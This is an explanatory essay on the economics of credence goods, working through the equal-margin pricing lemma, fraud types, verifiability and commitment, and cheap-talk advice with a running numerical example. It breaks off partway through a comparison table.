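# Credence goods and equal-margin pricing: when an expert's honesty benefits the client

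## What a credence good is and how the market for one is modelled

A credence good is a good or service whose buyer cannot judge, even after using it, whether it was the one she needed. Car repair is the standard example. A driver takes a broken-down car to a garage, the mechanic replaces a part, and the car runs again. She now knows that the repair was enough, but not whether a cheaper one would also have worked. Medicine and taxi rides present the same problem. A patient who recovers after an operation may never learn whether she needed it, and a stranger to a city who reaches her hotel cannot tell whether the driver took the short route.

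In all these trades, the seller diagnoses the problem, recommends a treatment and then sells it, so he may profit from bad advice. Economists have asked when he will still tell the truth, and much of their answer concerns his prices. If he earns the same margin on every treatment, he has no financial reason to lie.

The term "credence good" belongs to a classification of goods by how buyers learn about quality, which the economist Phillip Nelson began in 1970. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) give clothes as an example of a search good, because a shopper can inspect them before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after experiencing it.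 They write that someone who rents specialised knowledge "can evaluate only the results and not the procedure" (quoted in Schwarz's 2020 lecture slides, *Credence Goods*).

Edi Karni returned to the subject decades later in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020), which traces the problem to two causes. The client lacks the expertise to assess what she needs, and it is cheaper for one supplier to diagnose and repair than for two suppliers to split the work. If splitting the work added no cost, she could buy the diagnosis from someone who doesn't sell repairs. The paper also distinguishes this problem from the better-known "lemons" problem that George Akerlof described in 1970, in which the seller of a used car knows of defects that the buyer cannot see. In a credence-good market, the hidden information is about what the buyer needs rather than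 the quality of the good.

Even afterwards, it is hard for a client to judge whether the expert provided the right service. Winand Emons observes in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that brake shoes changed too early work just as well as those changed on time, and that a patient who has lost a healthy appendix feels no different from one who has lost a diseased one. Later trouble does not prove neglect either, since a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was sound at the last check-up.

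Some economists use "credence good" in a different sense, for products such as organic food or dolphin-friendly tuna, whose buyers know exactly what they want but cannot tell whether they got it. Dulleck and colleagues set that literature aside. The theory of honest experts has little to do with it, because these buyers do not need a diagnosis.

### Two problems and two treatments

Early models of these markets gave conflicting results, often from similar assumptions. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, organized these results with a single model in which the client has one of two problems and the expert sells two treatments. The version here keeps that structure and follows Hu and Lei (2023), in *Information transmission in monopolistic credence goods markets*, who let the client choose her treatment after hearing the advice.

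The client (she) has a problem that is either minor or serious. She loses l1 if a minor problem stays uncured and l2 if a serious one does. She knows only that her problem is serious with probability q. The expert (he) finds out which it is by diagnosing her, at no cost to either of them. His minor treatment costs him c1 and cures only the minor problem. His serious treatment costs him a larger amount, c2, and cures both. He charges p1 for the minor treatment and p2 for the serious one, so his margins are p1 − c1 and p2 − c2.

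Everything except the diagnosis is common knowledge, so the client knows the expert's costs and can work out the expert's margins from the price list. In practice, few drivers know what a gearbox costs a garage, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede that the assumption is very strong.

The game runs in this order:

1. The expert posts the prices p1 and p2.
2. The client visits him, and he learns whether her problem is minor or serious.
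3. He sends her a message, in effect a recommendation.
4. She chooses the minor treatment, the serious treatment or no treatment, and pays the posted price of whatever she chose.

In each cell of the table below, the client's payoff stands first and the expert's second.

| | No treatment | Minor treatment | Serious treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minor problem** | −l1, 0 | −p1, p1 − c1 | −p2, p2 − c2 |
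| **Serious problem** | −l2, 0 | −p1 − l2, p1 − c1 | −p2, p2 − c2 |

The expert's payoffs are the same in both rows because, once he has posted his prices, his profit depends on what the client buys and not on what is wrong with her. The client's payoff differs between the rows except in the last column. If she buys the serious treatment, she pays p2 and is cured whichever problem she had, so she cannot tell afterwards whether she needed it. If she buys the minor treatment, she learns which problem she had, because that treatment works only on a minor one.

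A companion paper, *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (Hu and Lei, 2023), adds two assumptions. Each treatment is worth its cost when the client has the matching problem (l1 > c1 and l2 > c2), and curing the serious problem creates more value than curing the minor one (l2 − c2 > l1 − c1).

A numerical example makes the stakes concrete. Let l1 = 50, l2 = 150, c1 = 20, c2 = 60 and q = 0.2. A client who buys nothing expects to lose 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 150 = 70. If every client gets the treatment that fits her problem, curing a minor problem creates 50 − 20 = 30 and curing a serious one creates 150 − 60 = 90, so the total surplus per client is

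0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 90 = 42.

Prices only divide this sum of 42 between the client's gain over buying nothing (the client value) and the expert's profit.

The surplus is much smaller if every client gets the same treatment. The serious treatment removes the whole expected loss of 70 at a cost of 60, leaving a surplus of 10. The minor treatment removes 40 of the expected loss at a cost of 20, leaving a surplus of 20. The diagnosis therefore adds 22 to the best surplus possible without it, provided that the expert acts on it or reports it truthfully.

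Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model is the case l1 = l2 = v, with a cost d to the client for each visit to an expert. They write h for the q used here. Their example is a car that will not start. It is equally useless whether it needs oil or a new engine, so a successful repair is worth v either way. They grant that medicine is different, since an untreated cancer does far more harm than an untreated benign growth. When the losses are equal, the minor repair creates the larger surplus because it is cheaper. Their case therefore violates the last restriction in Hu and Lei's credibility paper, but not the restrictions in the cheap-talk paper, which allow the losses to be in any order.

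### Three kinds of fraud

*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) uses a broken car cooler to illustrate what can go wrong. If the mechanic replaces only the gasket when the car needs a new cooler, the leak soon returns; this is undertreatment. If he installs a new cooler when a new gasket would have been enough, he overtreats. If he replaces the gasket but bills for a cooler, he overcharges. The survey also collects field evidence of fraud from garages, taxis and dental practices.

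These frauds differ in what they cost and in what the client must be unable to do for them to work. Suppose the expert in the numerical example posts p1 = 30 and p2 = 110, so that his margins are 10 and 50. Suppose also that the client has a minor problem and, for now, that she buys whatever he recommends. Honest treatment earns him 10. If he overtreats her, he earns 50, and the extra 40 he spends on the serious treatment is wasted. If he gives her the minor treatment and bills for the serious one, he earns 110 − 20 = 90, and nothing is wasted because the extra 80 she pays goes to him. Overcharging does become wasteful later, when people who fear it put off repairs or stay away. In both frauds, she pays 110 and her problem is cured.

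The mechanic can overcharge only if the client cannot see, or cannot prove, which treatment he performed. When he can overcharge, he has no reason to overtreat, because he earns 90 by billing for a cooler he doesn't install and only 50 by installing one she doesn't need. Dulleck and Kerschbamer conclude that overtreatment is a worry only where something already prevents overcharging. Overtreatment also requires that the client not know which treatment her problem needs, which is always the case in a market for credence goods. She may watch the mechanic fit the new cooler and check every line of the invoice without learning that a gasket would have been enough.

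Undertreatment differs from the other kinds of fraud because the client usually notices it, for example when her car still leaks after the repair. The expert can get away with it only if she has no remedy, either because no rule obliges him to fix the problem or because she cannot prove to a court that it remains. At the same prices, an expert who treats a serious problem honestly earns 50. If he provides the minor treatment and bills for the serious one, he earns 90, while the client pays 110 and still bears the loss of 150 from the untreated problem.

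### Verifiability, liability and commitment

Models of credence goods differ mainly in which of these gaps they close. Under *verifiability*, the client can observe and prove which treatment the expert performed, so the expert cannot bill for a different one. A taximeter does this for time and distance. Garages come close when they hand over the broken parts, and restorers of historic cars often photograph each step of the work. Verifiability prevents overcharging, but the expert can still provide too much or too little treatment. Which he prefers depends on his margins. At prices of 30 and 110, he prefers to sell the serious treatment to everyone. At prices of 45 and 75, his margins are 25 and 15, so he prefers to sell the minor one, even to a client it will not cure.

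*Liability* means that the expert must cure the problem, which rules out undertreatment. A taxi passenger enforces it by paying only on arrival, and a repair warranty has a similar effect. Liability alone does not stop the expert from billing for more than he did. A taxi ride combines payment on arrival with a meter, so the passenger's remaining worry is a detour, which is a form of overtreatment.

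Both assumptions hold only imperfectly in practice. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, a survey of experiments by Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), points out that a mechanic can show a customer worn parts from somebody else's car, and that a patient has little hope of checking what an infusion contains. Liability is hard to enforce because the result is hard to prove. A patient knows whether her headache has gone but cannot prove it to a court. A repaired car may also break down a month later for reasons unrelated to the repair, such as its owner's neglect.

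Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that every earlier model had assumed either verifiability or liability, explicitly or implicitly, and that none had assumed both. The choice largely determined which fraud the model's author studied. Economists still use these assumptions. For example, Vranceanu, Lamiraud and Bouhlel (2026), in *Overpricing and Fairness in Markets for Credence Services*, assume liability without verifiability, so they study experts who pass off minor problems as severe. If neither assumption holds, the expert does best by giving every client the minor treatment and charging her for the serious one. Clients who foresee this stay away, and the market may collapse.

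The third standard assumption, *commitment*, restricts the client instead of the expert. She must accept the treatment he recommends once he has diagnosed her. The nature of the work can commit her even without a contract. A mechanic has to take a gearbox apart to find a broken part inside it, and by then it makes little sense to carry the pieces to another garage. Similarly, Chiu and Karni note that when a surgical diagnosis requires an invasive procedure, the cost of a second opinion becomes prohibitive.

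Many economists drop the assumption of commitment and let the client accept or reject the expert's recommendation, but not choose something else. This fits a patient who cannot prescribe for herself. Hu and Lei go further and let the client choose anything on the price list, as when an investor is advised to buy a risky portfolio but buys a cautious one, or a passenger insists on her own route. They keep the assumption of verifiability, so the client gets what she pays for. They don't need to assume liability, since a client who picks the minor treatment for a serious problem has made the choice herself.

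### What the client can learn from advice

When the client is free to choose, the expert's recommendation is a message that costs him nothing to send and that she cannot check. Economists call this *cheap talk*, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel formalised in 1982. Cheap talk can be informative. For example, two friends who want to meet will tell each other truthfully where they are, because neither gains from lying. An expert's recommendation is less reliable when one answer pays him more than the other.

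How much the client should believe depends on how often he lies. Imagine 100 clients, of whom 20 have a serious problem and 80 a minor one. If the expert tells the truth to all of them, the word "serious" makes the serious problem certain. Now let him give a false alarm to a quarter of those with minor problems. He then says "serious" to 40 people, and for 20 of them it is true, so a client who hears it should put the probability at one half. In general, if he always reports a serious problem truthfully and raises a false alarm in a share x of minor cases, the probability after "serious" is

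q / (q + (1 − q)x).

This is Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. If he gives false alarms to everyone (x = 1), the formula returns the original q of 0.2, so she has learned nothing.

At the earlier prices of 30 and 110, a client who puts the probability at one half expects to lose 100 if she buys nothing. The minor treatment would cost her 30 plus an even chance of losing 150, or 105 in expectation, and the serious treatment would cost 110, so she buys neither. A moderate amount of lying can therefore lose the expert the sale altogether, even with clients he warned truthfully.

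Economists predict how much he will lie by looking for an *equilibrium* (technically, a perfect Bayesian equilibrium), in which each player does as well as possible given what the other does, and the client's beliefs match the expert's actual behaviour. Honest advice is not an equilibrium at these prices. If the client always believed the expert when he said "serious", she would pay 110 to avoid a loss of 150. The expert would earn 50 by saying "serious" and 10 by saying "minor", so he would say "serious" to everyone, and her belief would be wrong.

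In one equilibrium, the client ignores what the expert says. Her belief stays at 0.2, and she compares an expected loss of 70 without treatment, an expected cost of 30 + 0.2 × 150 = 60 with the minor treatment, and a price of 110 for the serious one. She buys the minor treatment whatever he says, so he has no reason to say anything different. She is 10 better off than with no treatment and he earns 10, so together they gain 20 of the 42 that correct treatment would create.

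In a *fully-disclosing equilibrium*, the expert's message always reveals the true problem. This price list has no such equilibrium. A price list can have several equilibria, and Hu and Lei assume that the players settle on an *expert-optimal* one, which gives the expert his highest payoff under that list. At prices of 30 and 110, that payoff is the 10 he already earns. He could earn more only by posting a different list, which he can do before the client arrives.

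## Why equal margins remove the reason to lie

Dulleck and Kerschbamer worked out which prices an expert should post when his clients can verify the treatment and have to accept it once he has diagnosed them. The first lemma of their paper is that he should set the same margin on both treatments. In every equilibrium of their model, experts do this and give each client the treatment that fits her problem. This is true whether there is one expert or several, but clients gain the whole surplus if they can choose between two experts and nothing if there is only one.

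Commitment makes this game simpler than one in which the client picks her own treatment. Her only decision is whether to visit, which she makes after seeing the prices. The expert then diagnoses her problem, performs one of the two treatments and charges the price he posted for it. Because she never has to decide how far to believe his advice, Dulleck and Kerschbamer can solve the game backwards. They first work out what the expert does once a client has arrived, then whether a client who foresees this will come, and finally which prices serve the expert best. Economists call the outcome of such reasoning a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*.

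### What the expert does under each price list

The expert's profit depends only on which treatment he performs, so he performs the one with the larger margin. Every price list therefore falls into one of three classes.

On an overtreatment list, such as prices of 30 and 110, the serious treatment has the larger margin, and the expert gives it to everyone. On an undertreatment list, such as prices of 45 and 75, the minor treatment has the larger margin, and he gives that to everyone, including the clients it will not cure. At prices of 30 and 70, he earns 10 either way, so he has nothing to gain from the wrong treatment, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that he provides the right one.

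The client knows the mechanic's costs, so she can follow the same reasoning and predict from the price list what he will do, even though she cannot tell what is wrong with her car. At prices of 30 and 110, she expects the serious treatment whatever her problem is. A promise of honest service would not change her mind, since he would have a reason to break it as soon as she arrived. She stays at home, because a visit would cost her 110 for certain and not going costs her an expected 70.

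### Why a single expert chooses equal margins

Doing nothing costs a client 70 on average, so she visits only if what she expects to pay, plus any loss that the treatment fails to prevent, comes to at most 70. This limit determines how much a single expert can earn from each class of price list.

Under an overtreatment list, she pays p2 and is sure of a cure, so he can charge her up to 70. The serious treatment costs him 60, which leaves a profit of 10. Under an undertreatment list, she pays p1 and has an expected loss of 0.2 × 150 = 30, because the minor treatment will not cure a serious problem. He can therefore charge her no more than 40, and since the minor treatment costs him 20, he earns 20.

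Now let him post equal margins of m, which means prices of 20 + m and 60 + m. The client expects to pay

0.8 × (20 + m) + 0.2 × (60 + m) = 28 + m,

and no loss remains. He can raise m until this sum reaches 70, so the highest margin is 42 and the prices are 62 and 102.

| | Overtreatment list | Undertreatment list | Equal-margin list |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Margins** | p2 − c2 > p1 − c1 | p1 − c1 > p2 − c2 | p1 − c1 = p2 − c2 |
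| **What the expert does** | always the serious treatment | always the minor treatment | the treatment that fits |
| **Client's expected cost** | p2 | p1 + q × l2 | (1 − q) × p1 + q × p2 |
| **Most he can charge** | p2 = 70 | p1 = 40 | p1 = 62, p2 = 102 |
| **His profit per client** | 10 | 20 | 42 |

Equal margins earn him the most because he pays for any waste himself. The client's expected cost is 70 under every list in the last two rows, so whatever his treatment policy wastes comes out of his profit. Overtreatment wastes 40 on each of the 80 clients in 100 who have a minor problem, or 32 per client on average. Undertreatment saves him 40 on each of the 20 clients with a serious problem but leaves each of them with a loss of 150, a net waste of 110 each or 22 per client. In general, equal margins beat the best overtreatment list by

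(1 − q)(c2 − c1)

and the best undertreatment list by

q(l2 − (c2 − c1)).

Both amounts are positive whenever the serious treatment costs more than the minor one and the harm from a serious problem exceeds the extra cost of curing it. This holds however likely the serious problem is, as long as neither problem is certain. Dulleck and Kerschbamer derive the result for equal losses and remark that different losses would add notation without changing the result. A cost of visiting the expert would reduce what he can charge by the same amount.

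Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2016), in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, apply the lemma to figures from a laboratory market. A cure is worth 10 to the client, the minor and serious treatments cost the seller 2 and 6, the two problems are equally likely, and a client who stays out of the market receives 1.6. Prices must be whole numbers. The client accepts an undertreatment list only if the price of the minor treatment is at most 3, an overtreatment list only if the price of the serious one is at most 8, and an equal-margin list only if the price of the serious one is at most 10. The seller's highest margins are therefore 1, 2 and 4 respectively. Here overtreatment pays better than undertreatment, the reverse of the running example, but equal margins again pay best.

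The argument assumes that clients foresee fraud. Suppose they trusted the expert whatever his prices were. At prices of 30 and 110, a trusting client would expect to pay 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 110 = 46, well below 70, so she would come. He would then give her the serious treatment and earn 50, more than the 42 he can earn honestly. He gives up this option only because clients can work out his margins and stay away.

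The expert must also post both prices before the diagnosis. Dulleck and Kerschbamer discuss a 1999 model by Hugh Richardson in which the expert can fix only the price of a basic treatment in advance. After the diagnosis, he can tell the client that she needs a stronger treatment and quote her a price for it. She knows she might have a serious problem, so she will pay something extra for the stronger treatment. If she will pay more than the extra cost of providing it, he recommends it to every client.

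Commitment also matters, because a client who learns that her problem is minor would rather leave than pay 62 for the treatment. Leaving the problem alone would lose her only 50, so paying makes her 12 worse off than if she had stayed at home. A client with a serious problem pays 102 to avoid a loss of 150 and is 48 better off. The loss and gain balance on average (0.8 × 12 = 0.2 × 48), so a client who does not yet know her problem is just willing to come. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer state that commitment obliges a client to go ahead even when the price exceeds what the cure is worth to her. Dulleck and Kerschbamer believed that the lemma would still hold if clients could refuse, but Fong, Liu and Wright (2014), in *On the role of verifiability and commitment in credence goods markets*, found that fraudulent equilibria then exist whatever the costs and probabilities are.

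### What competition changes

Suppose two or more experts post prices at the same time, and each can serve as many clients as arrive. Equal margins prevail here too, because an expert who attracts clients with unequal margins could earn more from the same clients by switching to equal ones. An expert who posts 20 and 65 has margins of 0 and 5, so he gives everyone the serious treatment. Each client pays 65 and is 5 better off than if she had stayed at home. If he switched to 57 and 97, she would still pay 65 on average and gain 5, but his profit per client would rise from 5 to 37. An expert who posts 35 and 70 gives everyone the minor treatment and earns 15 per client. Each client pays 35 and expects to lose another 30, for the same total of 65, so he could also earn 37 from her by charging 57 and 97.

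The experts therefore compete with equal-margin lists, and each gains by undercutting the other. If one posts 57 and 97, a rival who posts 56 and 96 takes all the clients. The undercutting stops only when the margin reaches zero, at prices of 20 and 60. This is Bertrand competition, which requires only two experts. The client now pays 28 on average to remove an expected loss of 70, so she gains 42 and the experts earn nothing. An expert can't attract her with an unequal list without making a loss, because giving everyone the same treatment creates a surplus of at most 20.

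*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), an experiment on generative AI in credence-goods markets, bases its benchmark on the same argument. Given the prices the experiment allows, selfish experts should post prices of 3 and 7 and earn 1 per client. An expert who posts unequal margins should lose clients to experts who post equal ones.

Honesty thus fixes the total surplus at 42 but does not determine who receives it. At prices of 62 and 102, every client gets the right treatment but is no better off, on average, than without the expert. At prices of 20 and 60, she gets the same treatment and the whole surplus.

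Dulleck and Kerschbamer find the same contrast in a model by Winand Emons, in which experts have limited capacity, such as a fixed number of working hours. Each treatment costs an expert only the capacity it uses, and the serious one uses more. When demand exceeds capacity, the real cost of treating one client is the lost business from another. Experts then charge just enough more for the serious treatment to earn the same profit per hour on both, and they keep the whole surplus. When capacity is idle, both treatments are costless because the time has no other use, and competition pushes both prices to zero. Experts treat clients honestly in both cases. The relevant margins are therefore those over the true cost of the expert's time, which depends on how busy he is.

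Dulleck and Kerschbamer conclude that the expert's superior knowledge cannot by itself explain fraud. When experts cheat, at least one of the lemma's other assumptions must fail. For example, clients may differ from one another or be unable to check the work.

### The jump at equal margins

Clients get honest treatment only when the two margins are equal. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show this in a graph that holds the price of the minor treatment fixed and raises the margin on the serious one from zero. The table does the same for the running example, where the price of the minor treatment is fixed at 25, so its margin is always 5.

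| Price of the serious treatment | Its margin | What the expert does | Client value | Expert's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | always minor | 15 | 5 |
| 64 | 4 | always minor | 15 | 5 |
| 65 | 5 | the treatment that fits | 37 | 5 |
| 66 | 6 | always serious | 4 | 6 |
| 70 | 10 | always serious | 0 | 10 |

While the price of the serious treatment is below 65, it affects no one, because the expert never sells that treatment. At 65, the client's value rises from 15 to 37, because she no longer risks an uncured serious problem. Just above 65, that value drops sharply, because the expert sells the serious treatment to everyone, and it then falls by one for each further increase of one in the price.

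The client gets the benefit of equal margins only when they are exactly equal, and a price change of one in either direction harms her by far more than one. If the price rises from 65 to 66, she loses 33 and the expert gains 1. If it falls to 64, she loses 22 despite the lower price, because the expert stops providing the serious treatment.

### What an indifferent expert does

The entire jump depends on what the expert does when both treatments earn him the same margin. He then has no financial reason to lie, but none to tell the truth either. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an indifferent expert provides the right treatment and that this is common knowledge, so clients can count on it. Kerschbamer and colleagues call this a standard assumption, and *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* likewise states that the honest treatments in its benchmark hold "by assumption".

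Without it, other equilibria appear. Suppose clients of a single expert believe that he will give everyone the minor treatment if he posts equal margins above 30. At prices of 62 and 102, a client would then expect to pay 62 and lose another 30, so she would stay away. Her belief is consistent with his behaviour, because at equal margins he earns the same from either treatment. He does best to post 50 and 90, which earns him 30, and the client gains 12 because of her suspicion. If clients distrusted equal margins of any size, he would do best to post an undertreatment list. He would then earn 20, and 22 of the surplus would be lost.

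Clients' suspicion can also stop experts from competing on price. If clients believe that an expert with equal margins below 10 will mistreat them, two rivals can both charge 30 and 70, and neither gains by undercutting because lower prices would drive clients away. The assumption therefore makes experts honest and also fixes how they and their clients share the surplus.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer regard these other equilibria as implausible because experts probably feel some guilt about mistreating people. Suppose the guilt from giving the wrong treatment is as bad for the expert as losing an amount g of money. At equal margins he now strictly prefers the right treatment, however small g is, so the clients' suspicions can no longer be correct. He also stays honest when the margins differ by less than g. If g = 1 and the minor treatment is priced at 25, he is honest at any price for the serious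 treatment between 64 and 66, not only at 65. A single expert could then post prices of 61.9 and 102.4, for example, and still earn 42 on average.

They add that the guilt must be too small to outweigh the money at stake. *Social Norms and Cheating* (Chen, 2024) shows what can happen when the guilt is larger. In this model the expert dislikes both cheating and looking like a cheat, and both dislikes grow with his gain and the client's loss. The client can refuse the recommended treatment. In one example, a cure is worth 100, the treatments cost 40 and 80, and nine clients in ten have the serious problem. An untreated minor problem still leaves the client with 30, so without treatment she expects 0.1 × 30 = 3.

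With no aversion to cheating, the expert posts prices of 60 and 100. Both margins are 20, and the client's expected payoff is 4. When each of his two dislikes has a weight of 0.05, he raises the price of the minor treatment to 67.5 and remains honest, although the margin on that treatment is now 27.5. If he undertreated a client with a serious problem, he would gain 7.5 and she would lose 67.5. His two dislikes together would lower his payoff by a tenth of the 75 total, or 7.5, which would exactly cancel his gain. The client's expected payoff falls to 3.25. At weights of 0.25, he charges 70 and 100, and her expected payoff is 3, the same as without him. He treats every client correctly in all three cases, so a stronger aversion to cheating only transfers money from her to him.

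This does not always happen. When Chen sets the probability of the serious problem at one in ten, an expert without scruples undertreats. Moderate aversion to cheating makes him honest and raises the client's payoff from 27 to 29.25, but stronger aversion lowers it back to 27.

Kerschbamer and colleagues point out a more basic weakness in the guilt defence. When an expert is otherwise indifferent between treatments, slight ill will is enough to turn him against the client, just as slight goodwill is enough to make him serve her. A spiteful expert who earns the same on both treatments can harm her without losing money, so he gives the serious treatment to clients with a minor problem and the minor treatment to those with a serious one. He does so even when the margins differ slightly, so he has his own band of prices around the equal-margin line in which he always chooses wrongly, and no price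 list makes him honest. An expert who merely resents earning less than his client may also overtreat her, because the needless expense reduces her gain and costs him nothing. The lemma therefore requires experts who favour their clients when money is not at stake, and only evidence about real sellers, such as that from laboratory markets, can show whether they do.

### Uniform margins in real markets

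Dulleck and Kerschbamer think clients can verify the treatment in several important trades, including car repair, dental services and pest control, and they look for equal margins in such markets. Many garages and restorers of historic cars set a standard time for each job and charge a uniform hourly rate. They suggest that computer shops are another plausible case, since customers can check which quality they have received. They also report that insurance brokers and travel agents earn similar margins on all their products, even counting bonuses from providers, and often charge a fixed fee whatever the client buys.

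These examples illustrate the lemma but do not test it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer present no data on sellers' costs or the quality of their advice, and say only that hourly rates might be evidence of uniform margins. Their own discussion of capacity suggests a reason to doubt this. If a garage earns 20 on every hour it bills, a four-hour repair brings in 80 and a one-hour repair only 20. When the garage is fully booked, the mechanic gains nothing by recommending the long repair, because he could earn the same 80 from four short jobs, but when it is half empty he has good reason to recommend it.

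Later field studies collected in Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's survey cast doubt on some of the examples. Researchers who posed as customers of life-insurance agents in India found that the agents commonly recommended products that paid high commissions, and that as few as 5% of the recommendations were suitable. This is consistent with the lemma, which predicts bad advice when commissions differ, but it shows that margins in insurance sales are not generally equal. In a study of undercover visits to garages, more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. Computer repair shops in Austria cheated mainly by billing for too many hours, which are much harder for a customer to check than the parts inside a computer she has bought.

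The garage study cannot show which assumption failed. The mechanics may have earned more on the repairs they recommended, or they may have earned the same on every repair and recommended the wrong ones anyway. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know what each repair cost the garage as well as which repair the car needed.

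## How much the client gains when she is free to refuse

At prices of 62 and 102, a single expert earns 42 per client only because clients have agreed in advance to accept his recommendation. If they can refuse it, he loses the 80 out of every 100 clients who have a minor problem, because none of them will pay more than 50 for a cure.

The expert cannot win these clients back by telling them that their problem is serious. If clients believed him, he would say it to everyone, so they would learn nothing from it. A client who expects to lose 70 without treatment will not pay 102, so the price list that earns the expert the most from committed clients earns him nothing from clients who can refuse.

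In *Irrelevance of personalized pricing under strategic market segmentation*, a later version of their 2023 cheap-talk paper, Hu and Lei work out which prices the expert should post instead if the client may buy either treatment or neither.

### Why every message must earn the same

The expert's profit depends only on what the client buys, so if one message earned him more on average than the others, he would send it to every client, whatever the diagnosis. If he uses several messages in equilibrium, they must therefore all earn him the same average profit.

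How much a message can earn depends on what the client believes after hearing it. Let r be the probability she then gives to a serious problem. The minor treatment helps her only if the problem is minor, so she will pay at most (1 − r) × l1 for it. The serious treatment removes her whole expected loss, so she will pay up to (1 − r) × l1 + r × l2. With the numbers of the running example, his profit is at most

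50(1 − r) − 20 = 30 − 50r

on the minor treatment and

50 + 100r − 60 = 100r − 10

on the serious one.

| Client's belief r | Most he can earn on the minor treatment | Most he can earn on the serious treatment | Better of the two | Quasiconcave envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −10 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
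| 1 | −20 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The expert's messages can move the client's belief up or down, but under Bayes's rule her beliefs must average to q. If q is 0.2, at least one message must leave her with a belief of 0.2 or less. The table shows that he can earn at most 30 at such a belief. Since all his messages earn him the same amount, he can earn at most 30 from any of them.

The same reasoning applies at any q below the belief at which selling the serious treatment earns as much as selling the minor one to a client who is sure she needs only that. This threshold solves l1 + r(l2 − l1) − c2 = l1 − c1, which gives

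r = (c2 − c1) / (l2 − l1),

or 40/100 = 0.4 in the example. For every q below 0.4, his profit cannot exceed l1 − c1 = 30.

The last column of the table shows this limit. As the client's belief q rises from 0 to 1, the better of the two profits starts at 30, dips to just under 17 at about q = 0.27, and then climbs to 90. A *quasiconcave* curve may rise and then fall, but it has no dips. The quasiconcave envelope is the lowest such curve that nowhere lies below the original. In this example, it is flat at 30 until q = 0.4 and then follows the original curve. The height of the envelope at q is the most the expert can earn. Between 0 and 0.4 the envelope lies above the original curve, so he gains by giving advice. At q = 0.2, he would earn 20 by saying nothing and selling everyone the minor treatment for 40, but he can earn 30 by giving advice.

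Hu and Lei take this method from Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid's work on cheap talk by senders who care only about what the listener does. Their credibility paper compares the envelope with the straight line from 30 to 90. At q = 0.2 the line's height is 42, which is what the expert would earn if monitoring guaranteed that his advice was honest.

The expert would do no better if he could quote a price after the diagnosis, to suit what he had just told the client. The paper's new title refers to this finding. At q = 0.2, one best plan for an expert who could do this is to leave some clients sure that their problem is minor and the rest believing that theirs is serious with probability 0.4. He would charge the first group 50 for the minor treatment and the second group 90 for the serious one. He can achieve the same by putting both prices on one list. A client in the first group has no use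 for the serious treatment, and a client in the second prefers it at 90 because the minor treatment would cost her 110, counting an expected loss of 60. Hu and Lei prove that one list is enough for any number of problems, but the result fails if the expert does not need an incentive to send the right message.

### Honest advice at prices of 50 and 90

The expert can reach the limit of 30 and still tell every client the truth. To earn 30 from a client who knows that her problem is minor, he must charge her 50 for the minor treatment, which is all she will pay. If he tells the truth, his other message makes her certain that the problem is serious, and she would then pay up to 150 for the serious treatment. However, if he charged more than 90 and she always bought, the word "serious" would earn him more than 30, and he would say it to everyone. He therefore charges 90. The general formulas are

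p1 = l1 and p2 = c2 + (l1 − c1).

These are equal-margin prices, with a margin of 30 on each treatment.

At these prices, no one can do better given what the others do. A client who hears "minor" pays 50 to avoid a loss of 50, so she is just willing to buy. A client who hears "serious" pays 90 to avoid a loss of 150. The minor treatment would cost her 50 and leave her with the full loss. The expert earns 30 from either message, so he gains nothing by lying.

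All of the client's gain comes from the serious cases. She saves 60 when her problem is serious and nothing when it is minor, so before the diagnosis her expected gain is

q[(l2 − c2) − (l1 − c1)] = 0.2 × (90 − 30) = 12.

Added to the expert's 30, this makes up the full surplus of 42.

If clients were committed, the expert would keep all 42. The right to refuse transfers 12 of this to the client without reducing the total. It directly protects only clients with a minor problem, who will not pay more than 50. This limits the expert's margin on the minor treatment to 30. Because he must earn the same margin from both messages, clients with a serious problem benefit from the same limit.

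### Other equilibria that pay the expert the same

Hu and Lei find many other equilibria when q is below 0.4. The expert gets 30 in all of them, but the client gets anywhere from 0 to 12.

In one group, the prices are still 50 and 90, but the expert raises some false alarms. He always reports a serious problem truthfully, and he also says "serious" in a share x of the minor cases. This costs him nothing, since he earns 30 either way. The client keeps buying the serious treatment as long as her belief after hearing "serious" is at least 0.4, because her expected loss is then at least 90. By the formula for false alarms, this allows x to be as high as 0.375. Each false alarm wastes 40 on an unnecessary treatment, and the client bears the whole cost, so her expected gain is

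12 − 0.8 × 40 × x = 12 − 32x.

She gains 4 on average if he raises a false alarm in a quarter of the minor cases, and nothing if he does so in 37.5% of them. He can also use more than two messages, such as "possibly serious" and "certainly serious", as long as each leaves her believing there is at least a 0.4 probability that the problem is serious and she buys the serious treatment after both.

In the second group, he charges more than 90 for the serious treatment and the client sometimes refuses it. Suppose he posts 50 and 150 and always tells the truth. A client who hears "serious" is indifferent between paying 150 for treatment and losing 150 without it. If she buys one time in three, he earns a third of his 90 margin on average, or 30, the same as he earns from a minor problem. He is therefore willing to be honest, but two in three clients with a serious problem go untreated.

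At prices between 90 and 150, the expert both raises false alarms and loses sales. At a price of 120, for example, he raises just enough false alarms to lower the client's belief to 0.7. At that belief she expects to lose exactly 120 if she refuses, and she buys half the time.

| Prices | What the expert says | What the client does after "serious" | Expert's profit | Client value | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
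| 50 and 90 | always the truth | always buys | 30 | 12 | 0 |
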